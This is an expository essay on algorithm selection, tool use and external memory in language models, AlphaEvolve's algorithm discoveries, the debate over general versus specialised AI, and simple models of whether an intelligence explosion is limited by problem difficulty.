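In 1976, John Rice described the *algorithm selection problem* of choosing which of several algorithms to run on a given instance. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) studied this problem for SAT solvers in *SATzilla*. A solver can be the fastest on some formulas and far slower than its rivals on others of the same type. The usual practice is to test all the solvers on a sample and keep only the one with the best average, which discards solvers that do poorly on average but are very fast on particular formulas.

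SATzilla instead chooses a solver for each formula. Its developers first run every solver on a large set of representative formulas. They also calculate *features* of each formula, which are quick measurements related to how hard it is. For each solver, they then fit a model that predicts the logarithm of its running time from the features. On a new formula, SATzilla takes these steps:

1. Run two solvers for a short fixed time, in case the formula is easy.
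2. Calculate the features. If this fails or takes too long, run a backup solver.
3. Predict every solver's running time and run the one with the lowest prediction.
4. If that solver crashes, run the next best.

SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, which more than 30 solvers entered. It beat every individual solver in three categories, though medals don't measure how much time it saved. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (2011) describes SATzilla as dominant in the competitions of those years but very complex. Calculating the features can take so long that SATzilla first uses another model to predict that time.

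Suppose a system can choose among 30 solvers. On each formula, one solver takes 10 seconds and the others take 1,000 seconds each, so a wrong choice takes 100 times as long. Each solver is the fast one equally often.

| Method | Average time |
|---|---|
| Always use the same solver | 967 seconds |
| Run all 30 in parallel on one processor | 300 seconds |
| Choose correctly 90% of the time | 109 seconds |
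| Always choose correctly | 10 seconds |

Choosing one solver beats running them all in parallel if the choice is right more than about 71% of the time. With only two solvers, running both takes 20 seconds, so the choice would have to be right 99% of the time. But some mistakes waste little time. Picking an 11-second solver instead of a 10-second one adds only one second, which is why Xu and colleagues predict running times instead of just training a model to name the best solver.

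A portfolio can't solve a formula faster than its best member for that formula. If all its members search for resolution proofs, the pigeonhole formulas still take exponential time. To avoid this, somebody has to write a solver that uses counting arguments and add it to the portfolio.

### Running code instead of narrating it

A language model with access to a Python interpreter can write a short program, run it, and read the result. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) compares the number of tokens this takes with the number needed to describe every step in words.

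| Task | Tokens for a program | Tokens for a description of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a check N times | Constant | At least proportional to N |
| Solve n linear equations in n unknowns | Constant | About n² for a sketch, n³ in full |
| Search a network of V points and E links | Constant | At least proportional to V + E |

A program that calls a library is a few dozen tokens long, even for a system of 100 parity equations, which would take about a million tokens to work through in words. The program stays this short as the system grows only if the data are already in a file. A system of n equations has about n² coefficients, so a model that has to copy them into its program needs about n² tokens.

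The interpreter also has to carry out all n³ steps, so the growth rate is the same, but each step takes far less computation. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, or about 10¹⁶ for a million tokens. An ordinary program does elimination on 100 equations in about a million operations.

Lin and Xu also prove that a tool lets a model produce answers it otherwise almost never could. Their proof uses a function whose output is m random bits. The tool looks up the output, while a model without the tool guesses it correctly with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about 10⁻⁷⁷ for 256 bits. They present this function as an idealised version of scrambling functions such as SHA-256, but the proof doesn't apply to SHA-256 itself, because a model could follow its published procedure token by token. For ordinary calculations, the better argument for tools is that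 they use fewer tokens.

Lin and Xu trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on the same 10,000 mathematics problems. Only one version could run Python. The table gives the percentage of test problems each version solved, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. AIME is an American school competition, and Omni-MATH-512 is a set of 512 difficult competition problems.

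| Test | One attempt, text only | One attempt, with Python | 256 attempts, text only | 256 attempts, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63 | 78 | 90 | 97 |
| AIME 2025 | 52 | 68 | 87 | 97 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 36 | 51 | 68 | 82 |

Python helped even on the Omni-MATH problems that another model had rated least suited to computation, where the gap at 256 attempts was about nine percentage points. One reason is that the model can do the reasoning itself and use a program to check the possibilities. In one geometry problem about polygons, it derived an equation and then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 permitted pairs of numbers. When Lin and Xu changed the training to encourage earlier use of code, the model ran 3.3 programs per AIME 2025 problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy did not measurably change. These results all come from one small model, so the gaps may differ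 for the leading models of 2026.

### Adding an external memory

A long calculation also needs somewhere to store intermediate results. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a single fixed transformer is not *Turing complete*, while an agent with an external memory is. A system is Turing complete if it can compute anything a program can, given enough time and storage.

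Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with a chain of thought can run every polynomial-time algorithm, but their proof lets numerical precision grow with the length of the text. The simplest result of Qiao and colleagues keeps precision fixed, so the two do not conflict. With a fixed number of digits, the signals that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and small attention weights round to zero. Such a transformer cannot get every sum of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1 right, because each additional 1 changes the answer.

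Qiao and colleagues also consider unlimited precision. They prove that if a transformer has L layers, changing one earlier token in an input of n tokens changes the output scores by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends only on the transformer. With three layers, this limit is about 250 times smaller at a million tokens than at a thousand. Changing one digit of a sum changes the answer, however long the sum is. So if the model must always prefer the right token by some fixed margin, it fails on long enough inputs.

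When no margin is required, they prove a weaker result, that training has probability zero of producing a transformer that always succeeds. They assume that random training spreads the weights over a continuous range and that only a limited number of chains of thought are acceptable for each input. They leave open what happens with unlimited precision and without these assumptions. Other researchers have proved that fixed-size transformers are Turing complete under different assumptions, so the negative results depend heavily on the chosen model.

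The positive result is simpler. The agent stores text in a memory and repeats a loop:

1. A transformer reads the memory and decides whether to stop or what to do next.
2. A simple tool retrieves the relevant text, and a transformer carries out one small step on it.
3. Another simple tool writes the result back to the memory.

Each round carries out one step of a Turing machine, so a computation of t steps takes at most t + 1 decisions. The memory lets the agent handle inputs of any length but doesn't save any steps, so an exponential-time method still takes exponential time.

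Qiao and colleagues tested the loop on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. The tools could only find and replace text, so the language model still had to do every calculation. With 30 operations, the agent was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the same model answering in one go, across the three models tested. GLM4.5-air gained the most over all expressions, with accuracy rising from 72.9% to 83.4%. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but the number of answers that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90. The agent was sometimes less accurate on short expressions, because a mistake in any of its many calls makes the answer wrong. The expressions are much too short to test the theorems about unlimited length, but the results show that doing one small step at a time can reduce errors.

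### Writing new algorithms

Google DeepMind has built a series of systems that discover algorithms. AlphaTensor (2022) learned by trial and error to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, and worked only on that problem. FunSearch (2023) worked on several kinds of problem, using a language model to propose versions of a single function, usually 10 to 20 lines long. AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) can change whole files with hundreds of lines. It uses stronger language models and needs thousands of proposals, where FunSearch needed millions.

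AlphaEvolve works as follows:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and provides an evaluation function that scores any new version.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other programs and their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new program, beginning with easy tests and continuing only if the results are good.
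5. It stores the program with its score and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps varied programs as well as the best ones so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early. Like universal search, AlphaEvolve tests programs until one works well, but its language model directs most of the effort to plausible ones. AlphaEvolve did worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier results, and when they used only a small language model.

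### Multiplying four-by-four matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though it needs more additions. A 4 × 4 matrix consists of four 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to a standard numerical search program, and the improved program found a method that takes 48.

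The same method works on larger matrices if each is split into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and the method is applied again to multiply the blocks. Each level of splitting replaces one multiplication with 48 multiplications of matrices with a quarter as many rows and columns. For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications therefore grows as n^(log₄ 48), or about n^2.7925, compared with n^2.8074 for Strassen's method. When n = 1,024, five levels of splitting take about 255 million multiplications, while Strassen's method takes 282 million and the schoolbook method 1.07 billion.

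Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that AlphaEvolve's method was useful, because it uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the number of real multiplications would be between 50 and 144. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed this problem by transforming the method into an equivalent one that uses only fractions. They also note that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve, which weakens Novikov and colleagues' claim to the first improvement in 56 years. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a third version, which also uses fractions and has smaller rounding errors.

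The better exponent still has little practical value. If additions are counted as well, the direct version by Dumas and colleagues takes about 10.84 · n^2.7925 operations, while Strassen's original method takes about 7 · n^2.8074, so the new method needs fewer operations only when n exceeds about 6 trillion. Dumas and colleagues also give a variant that lowers the coefficient from 10.84 to 7 by first rewriting the matrices in another form, but similar rewriting speeds up Strassen's method too. Davis also points out that theorists already had methods that take about n^2.37 operations, although these are too slow for matrices of any realistic size.

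AlphaEvolve reduced the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix formats. For a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix, the number fell from 66 to 63, while for two 3 × 3 matrices it stayed at 23. A general system therefore improved on AlphaTensor's results for the one problem AlphaTensor was built to solve. However, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, which is still fewer than AlphaEvolve's 48.

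### Other results and later systems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. For instance, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. Davis notes that the proven upper limit is 868, so the new record narrows the gap only slightly.

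At Google, AlphaEvolve's programs produced these gains:

| Program | Gain |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications for training Gemini | 23% faster on average, and 1% less total training time |
| An already optimised attention routine | 32% faster |

The data-centre program is a good example of a specialised algorithm. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The program gives the machine a score of

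−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. If a job would use half of both resources, the score is −3. If it would use half the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory, the score is −5.8. The last two terms penalise imbalance, because a machine that runs out of one resource can't use what remains of the other. AlphaEvolve selected this formula by simulating Google's own workloads, so another company's data centres might need a different one.

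Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. It also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine when all had equal computing budgets. Yu and colleagues' rewritten SAT solver is a more direct test against human experts, since it narrowly beat the official winner of the 2025 competition. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how engineers used AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data.

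### Where writing algorithms stops helping

AlphaEvolve needs an evaluation function that a computer can run. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes tasks requiring manual experiments. A *Nature* headline called AlphaEvolve a general-purpose science AI, but Davis objects that the range of problems it can address is remarkably narrow. AlphaEvolve is general in that the same loop works on problems about matrices, spheres and data centres, but only after someone has defined how to score solutions to each problem.

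Defining that score can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. A good score also doesn't prove that an algorithm is correct. AlphaEvolve tested its faster attention routine on random inputs during the search, and human experts then had to confirm that the final version was correct for every input.

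The search also takes a lot of computing. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single evaluation. A thousand such evaluations would take 100,000 hours. If the resulting program saved 1% of computing time, it would have to replace 10 million hours of computing to save as much as the search used. Google's training runs and data centres can reach that scale, but most programs cannot. Davis criticises DeepMind for not publishing how much computing and human time its results took, or how many attempts failed. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate the total computing and labour behind an AlphaEvolve discovery.

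Most of the gains are constant factors, partly because of what the evaluation measures. Timing a program on inputs of ordinary size can show that it is 23% faster, but not how its step count grows as inputs get larger. Matrix multiplication is an exception, because a finite list of 48 products is easy to check and determines a growth rate for matrices of every size. In other cases, a proof checker can verify the result, as Lean did for Claude's algorithms for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. Those two algorithms are the clearest cases so far of an AI improving a growth rate, though only by a tiny amount. The k-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced would be a much larger improvement in theory, if they survive review.

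A program written by an AI cannot beat a proven lower bound that covers all programs. For example, perfect play in generalised chess takes exponential time, whoever writes the algorithm. AlphaEvolve has helped to establish limits of this kind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) cites work in which researchers used AlphaEvolve to prove new results about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to the travelling salesman problem, for distances like those on a road map.

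## One general system or many specialised ones

AlphaEvolve runs the same loop on many problems, but each program it writes does a single job. Whether the system is general or specialised depends on whether one is describing the loop or the programs. A public dispute in December 2025 was about a similar ambiguity. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said that general intelligence does not exist, even in humans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing two ideas.

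### LeCun against Hassabis

According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun argued on a podcast that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. One of his examples was chess, which computers play far better than people because human memory is too small to explore many lines of play. Sullivan's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* quotes LeCun as saying that people feel general because they are general in all the problems they can imagine, but "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine". Sullivan also gives a common reply, that someone who isn't the best at every task is still a generalist compared with a calculator.

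One of the mathematical arguments LeCun gives for his view is a count. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each is on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort those signals into two groups. A brain that can store N bits has at most 2^N possible states, so it could learn only a tiny fraction of these sortings, even if N were a quadrillion. That is correct, but a collection of specialised programs that takes up N bits in total faces practically the same limit. Almost all of the sortings have no pattern, so nobody needs them. The count shows that no finite system can do everything, but it gives no reason to prefer many systems to one.

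Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of task it learns. But he wrote that a general architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he regards both human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also used the chess example to support his own view, arguing that it is remarkable that humans invented chess at all, and that brains evolved for hunting and gathering can play it as well as they do.

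The comparison with Turing machines is weak evidence of intelligence, because a programmable calculator with unlimited memory can run any program that someone types in, and nobody would call it intelligent. If learning means working out a rule from examples, Hassabis's claim is too strong. Putnam showed how to construct, for any program that predicts digits, a computable sequence that the program always gets wrong, however much time, memory or data it has. The claim is more plausible for a learner that can also receive instructions, since a patient person with enough paper can follow any program step by step.

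Hassabis and LeCun still disagreed in May 2026. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Hassabis considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) possible within five years, while LeCun maintained that current AI is not intelligent.

### Universal intelligence

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with *universal intelligence*, a term that has an exact definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment μ exchanges signals with an agent π and pays it rewards that add up to at most 1. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that the agent can expect, and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The agent's universal intelligence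 is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment that respects the limit on rewards. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit.

In one simple environment, the agent receives a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, so it should alternate between "up" and "down". An agent that keeps statistics only on its current observation and action never discovers this, but one that also takes its previous action into account does. Remembering more makes the agent better at many tasks at once, which raises its score.

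Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score. Suppose chess takes 100 bits to describe, and Deep Blue gets the full reward of 1 in chess and nothing in any other environment. Its score is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. An agent that gets a reward of only 0.1 in a single 10-bit environment scores about 10⁻⁴. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a strong player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They do not assume that humans score highly, because much of the brain is specialised for processing signals from the human senses.

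*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the formula gives too much weight to simple environments. It argues that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, but that these have almost no influence on the score. The exact threshold and the score both depend on the programming language. Nobody can calculate the score, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter present the score as a definition and leave a practical test to later work.

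### Finite energy and infinitely many tasks

In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues developed his position into a paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that humans have neither universal intelligence nor general intelligence in Hassabis's sense. Even if brains are roughly Turing machines, they write, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They conclude that AI research should stop aiming for generality and pursue specialised systems that outperform humans.

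Goldfeder and colleagues begin with the no-free-lunch theorems, from which they conclude that no learner can be best on every problem. Hassabis had already accepted this for finite systems. The theorems also apply to humans, which is consistent with Goldfeder and colleagues' view that humans are not general. But they also say that humans are extremely useful and can quickly learn an incredible range of things. If so, the theorems do not prevent a machine from having that range too. Nor do they determine how much performance a system loses on useful tasks by being broad.

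Goldfeder and colleagues restate the point in terms of energy. They argue that a system that concentrates finite energy on a few tasks should beat one that spreads it over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task would approach zero. If n tasks share energy E equally, each gets E/n, which approaches zero as n grows. But with unequal shares of E/2, E/4, E/8 and so on, every task gets some energy and the total never exceeds E.

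This also affects their claim that universal intelligence is infeasible because no finite system can be strong in every computable environment. The definition doesn't require that. The weights it gives to environments add up to at most 1, so for any margin of error, a finite list of environments determines the score to within that margin. A finite program can therefore come as close as we like to the highest possible score. Such a program might be far too large to build in practice, but the energy argument doesn't estimate the resources it would need.

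One can repair the energy argument by assuming that each task needs some minimum effort e of its own, so that the budget E covers at most E/e tasks. This version is weaker the more the tasks have in common. Suppose a thousand tasks each take 100 units of training, of which 90 go on skills that all of them need, such as reading and arithmetic. A thousand specialists need 100,000 units, while one system that learns the common skills once needs 10,090. If only 10 of the 100 units are common to all the tasks, the single system needs 90,010 and saves little.

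A system can also put off learning a task until someone asks for it, just as a person can wait to learn Portuguese, Finnish or Korean until one of them turns out to be useful. The budget then has to cover only the tasks that come up.

### Interference between tasks

Learning two tasks together can also hurt performance. Goldfeder and colleagues cite *negative transfer*, in which tasks compete for a network's capacity or require opposite changes to its weights. They acknowledge that joint training can help when the tasks share structure.

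A small statistical example shows when each effect is stronger. Suppose each of two tasks requires the learner to estimate a number, and the two true values differ by D. The learner has m noisy examples for each task, with variance σ². If it makes separate estimates, the average squared error of each is

σ² / m.

If it pools the examples and uses a single estimate for both tasks, the error for each is

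σ² / (2m) + D² / 4.

Pooling doubles the data, which halves the error due to noise, but the estimate tends towards a value halfway between the two correct answers. Pooling is better when m is less than 2σ²/D². With σ = 1 and D = 0.2, pooling is better below 50 examples per task, and separate learners are better above 50.

Specialists therefore do better when data are plentiful, and learning from related tasks works better when data are scarce. But a system that can identify which task it faces can combine the two approaches, learning what the tasks share from all the examples and how each task differs from that task's own examples. Interference is therefore much less of a problem for a large network that can tell its tasks apart.

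Goldfeder and colleagues find the same trade-off in biology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. They add that competition eliminates firms that do not perform well enough. However, selection favours whatever suits the conditions. An organism whose food supply keeps changing may need flexibility more than a beak ideal for one food, and a customer with a hundred small tasks may prefer one adequate system to a hundred excellent specialised ones.

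### Planning in the worst case

Much of what people mean by "doing anything" is planning, and Goldfeder and colleagues point out that planning is intractable in the worst case. In a standard formulation, a planning problem consists of facts that can be true or false, actions that change them, and a goal. With n facts there can be up to 2ⁿ situations, and even the shortest plan may be exponentially long, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an agent restricted to certain environments and goals can exploit their structure and avoid the worst cases.

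A specialised system can sometimes solve its problems in fewer steps than a general one, but a narrow class of problems can also be hard. A program that only plans delivery routes is specialised, yet its problem is NP-hard. A broad planner doesn't need more steps on an easy problem merely because it also accepts difficult ones. General SAT solvers, for example, are fast on many circuit formulas but take exponential time on others. A broad planner may still lose time working out which structure a problem has, but that loss is often small compared with the time it would take to solve the problem by the wrong method.

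### Folding proteins and folding laundry

The main empirical example in the paper is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its developers designed its network and training for that one task, and it set a new standard of accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that folded both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at folding proteins. But they do not compare AlphaFold with a broader system that had the same protein data and computing power, so its success is good evidence for focusing on proteins but does not show how much accuracy a broader system would lose.

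They also make an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different tasks to different parts of a network. They interpret *mixture-of-experts* models this way. These models contain many smaller networks called experts, and a small router network scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the one or few with the highest scores. With 64 experts of a billion parameters each and one expert per token, the model stores 64 billion parameters in its experts but uses only a billion of them for each token. Greater breadth then requires more memory but hardly any extra computing per token.

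Whether this is one system or many depends on where one draws the boundary. The experts specialise, so Goldfeder and colleagues can count these models as support. But developers usually train the experts and the router together, on the same data and with the same goal, and other parts of the network process every token. Developers don't normally assign the experts subjects such as chemistry or law. The specialities emerge in training and often don't match subjects a person would recognise. If such a model counts as specialised, then one can follow the advice to embrace specialisation and still build a single model for everything.

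### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They consider self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data without human labels, a promising route to SAI. They think *world models*, which predict the consequences of actions, may also help, but their definition requires neither. They do not expect one architecture to be best for everything.

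An SAI would be extremely general in the usual sense of the word. Most people who hope for AGI would accept a single learner that could overtake humans at medicine, plumbing and chess as an example of it, and so would probably most people who fear AGI. Defining SAI by learning instead of performance does not avoid the no-free-lunch theorems, because they apply to learners too. SAI avoids them by including only tasks that humans can do or that have some use, and a definition of AGI can include the same restriction.

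Measuring SAI requires a list of tasks on which to test learning speed, since a system may learn languages quickly and motor skills slowly. Goldfeder and colleagues find a similar problem in OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to most economically valuable work. They call that definition impossible to assess because the list of tasks to test keeps growing. But they leave open what makes a task useful, so two laboratories could rank the same systems differently.

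SAI adds an emphasis on speed. Hassabis's criterion allows unlimited time, memory and data, so a learner that needs a million years to learn to drive would meet it. Goldfeder and colleagues would rightly rate that learner very poorly. Their proposal improves on his criterion in this respect, but it is an argument for a fast general learner, which might then produce one specialist for proteins and another for laundry.

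### The bitter lesson

Several episodes in the history of AI seem to favour general systems. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years, general methods that make use of growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, deep search defeated Kasparov, dismaying researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. About twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

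Sutton acknowledges that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but he argues that it complicates a system and eventually holds back progress, while cheaper computing keeps improving search and learning. He concludes that researchers should build in methods for making discoveries rather than what people have already discovered.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept all this, but they distinguish knowledge of a domain from focus on it. They predict that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. Sutton's own examples fit this distinction, since Deep Blue used a general method but had special hardware and could play only chess. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, used one learning method for chess, Go and shogi, but trained a separate network for each game.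 The bitter lesson is about how to build a system, so it doesn't determine how many tasks the system should cover.

Growing computing budgets may still reduce the advantage of specialising. Suppose the error on a task is inversely proportional to the tenth root of the computing used for it. A general system that devotes a thousandth of its computing to proteins then has about twice the error of a specialist with the same total budget, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2. If the general system has a thousand times the specialist's total budget, the two tie, even if nothing it learns elsewhere helps with proteins. Specialising matters most where extra computing on the task still brings large improvements. If error is instead inversely proportional to the square root of computing, the general system has about 32 times the specialist's error at equal budgets.

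### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler also proposes many specialised systems, but from a different starting point. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to the habit of picturing a superintelligent AI as a single rational agent that pursues its own goals, and he proposes *Comprehensive AI Services* instead. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* explains that a service here delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time. Translating a document is one example. The definition excludes an agent that pursues an open-ended goal for as long as it exists.

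In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" has the same role as the G in AGI. No single service has to be general if the collection covers every task. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, which revisits the model in the era of large language models, counts AI research and development among the services. When no existing service can perform a new task, the research services can develop one that can. The collection can therefore keep expanding without an all-purpose agent at its centre. People can still choose to build agents in this model, but as products for particular purposes.

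Drexler's proposal limits what a system does and for how long, whereas LeCun and Hassabis disagree about the range of what a system can learn. The proposal is therefore compatible with very broad models. A language model that translates a document, stops, and then checks a contract for someone else performs two bounded services with the same weights. A narrow system can also pursue an open-ended goal, as a trading program does if it runs indefinitely to maximise profit.

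Dividing work among separate services can make mistakes harder to catch. If a job passes through ten services and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time. A single system can make just as many mistakes, but it may detect that a late step contradicts an early one. Separate services can do this only if someone has designed them to exchange the necessary information. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest available specialists for science and medicine and, where necessary, combining them into systems with carefully engineered coordination.

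### Which tasks favour which system

Specialists have the clearest advantage when the task is fixed and an exact method or a deep search helps, as in parity equations and chess. More general systems do better when the task changes. Kasparov, for example, would do better than a chess program if someone changed the rules of chess. General systems can also outperform a specialist at its own task, as AlphaEvolve did with AlphaTensor in matrix multiplication for several matrix sizes.

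A general system is often only slightly worse than specialised ones, because it can keep several specialists and choose between them, as SATzilla does with SAT solvers. Its disadvantage comes from sometimes choosing the wrong specialist and from the extra memory or computing time needed to store or run more than one.

Whether a specialised system is worth building also depends on how often its task comes up. If the system costs B to build and saves s per use, it pays for itself after B/s uses. One that costs a million dollars and saves a cent per use needs 100 million uses. Most requests to a language model are too rare or too varied to justify building a specialised system for them.

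## Whether problem difficulty limits a superintelligent AI

Even a very expensive AI system could pay for itself by designing better AI, because each improvement might speed up the search for the next. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Critics reply that the difficulty of designing more intelligent machines may grow faster than the designers' abilities.

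### Naam's calculation

The novelist Ramez Naam made this reply in two guest posts, which Hertling (2014) praised and then disputed in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. Naam draws an analogy with computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard, and even the fastest and least accurate approximations take about n² steps. He supposes that designing intelligence is an n² problem too.

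He originally calculated that an AI of intelligence 2 could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, taking the successor's intelligence to be the square root of its designer's. Gwern objects that the AI would not need to accept a worse successor, because it could copy itself. The calculation is also inconsistent, because the team that built this AI has intelligence 1 and so, by the same rule, could only have built an AI of intelligence √1, or 1.

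A revised calculation comes from Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated copy of the first post. Here the successor is 40% more intelligent than its designer, the next AI gains only 19%, and all the later gains together bring the total to one doubling. These numbers fit the rule

I_next = 2 · √I,

under which a team of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2. The sequence then runs 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, and never passes 4. If the difficulty grows as the k-th power instead of the square, the ceiling is 2^(k/(k−1)). That is about 2.8 for k = 3 but 2,048 for k = 1.1, so a small change in k separates a modest improvement from an enormous one.

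This rule has a ceiling only because each AI designs its successor from scratch. If an AI instead keeps its own design and spends its effort on the difference between that design and its successor's, then I_next² = I² + 4I. The sequence becomes 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and so on, which has no ceiling because the gain per round approaches 2.

Naam also gives the real example of Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. These processors then help to design the next ones, yet computing power doubled at a roughly constant rate, with no sudden take-off. *Why AI may not foom* notes that the industry's research budgets grew greatly over the same period, so better processors alone did not sustain even this steady rate. The example is therefore decent evidence that improvement in chips does not accelerate by itself, although people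 did most of the designing.

### Felten's comparison with chess

The computer scientist Ed Felten drew a similar conclusion from chess in a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess programs gained Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength, at a nearly constant rate for more than 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace. Felten supposes that designing machines is like this, so that exponential growth in the designer's intelligence produces only linear growth in its output. The rate of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence at time T would grow like T log T. This is barely faster than linear growth, since T log T is about 7 times T when T is 1,000 and only about 14 times T when T is a million.

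Felten considers this plausible but says that nobody can know whether machine design works this way. His comparison also depends on the choice of scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. If a program gains 400 points a decade, the same results therefore count as linear improvement in Elo and exponential improvement in its odds against a fixed opponent.

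### A simple growth model

The following model is only an illustration, but it shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that reaching intelligence I takes I^k units of research in total, that each improvement builds on the last, and that a system of intelligence I does I units of research per unit of time. Raising intelligence by a small amount dI costs k · I^(k−1) · dI, and in a short time dt the system does I · dt units of research. Setting the two equal gives

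dI/dt = I^(2−k) / k.

The table starts at I = 1. One unit of time is how long that first system would need to repeat all the research that led to it.

| k | Growth | Time to reach I = 10 | Time to reach I = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Infinite at time 1 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | Faster than steady, slower than exponential | 6.5 | 92 |
| 2 | Steady | 18 | 1,998 |
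| 3 | Slowing | 149 | 1.5 million |

Felten's assumption corresponds to a k just below 2. Naam is right that a k much above 1 rules out an explosion in this model, but intelligence still eventually passes every level.

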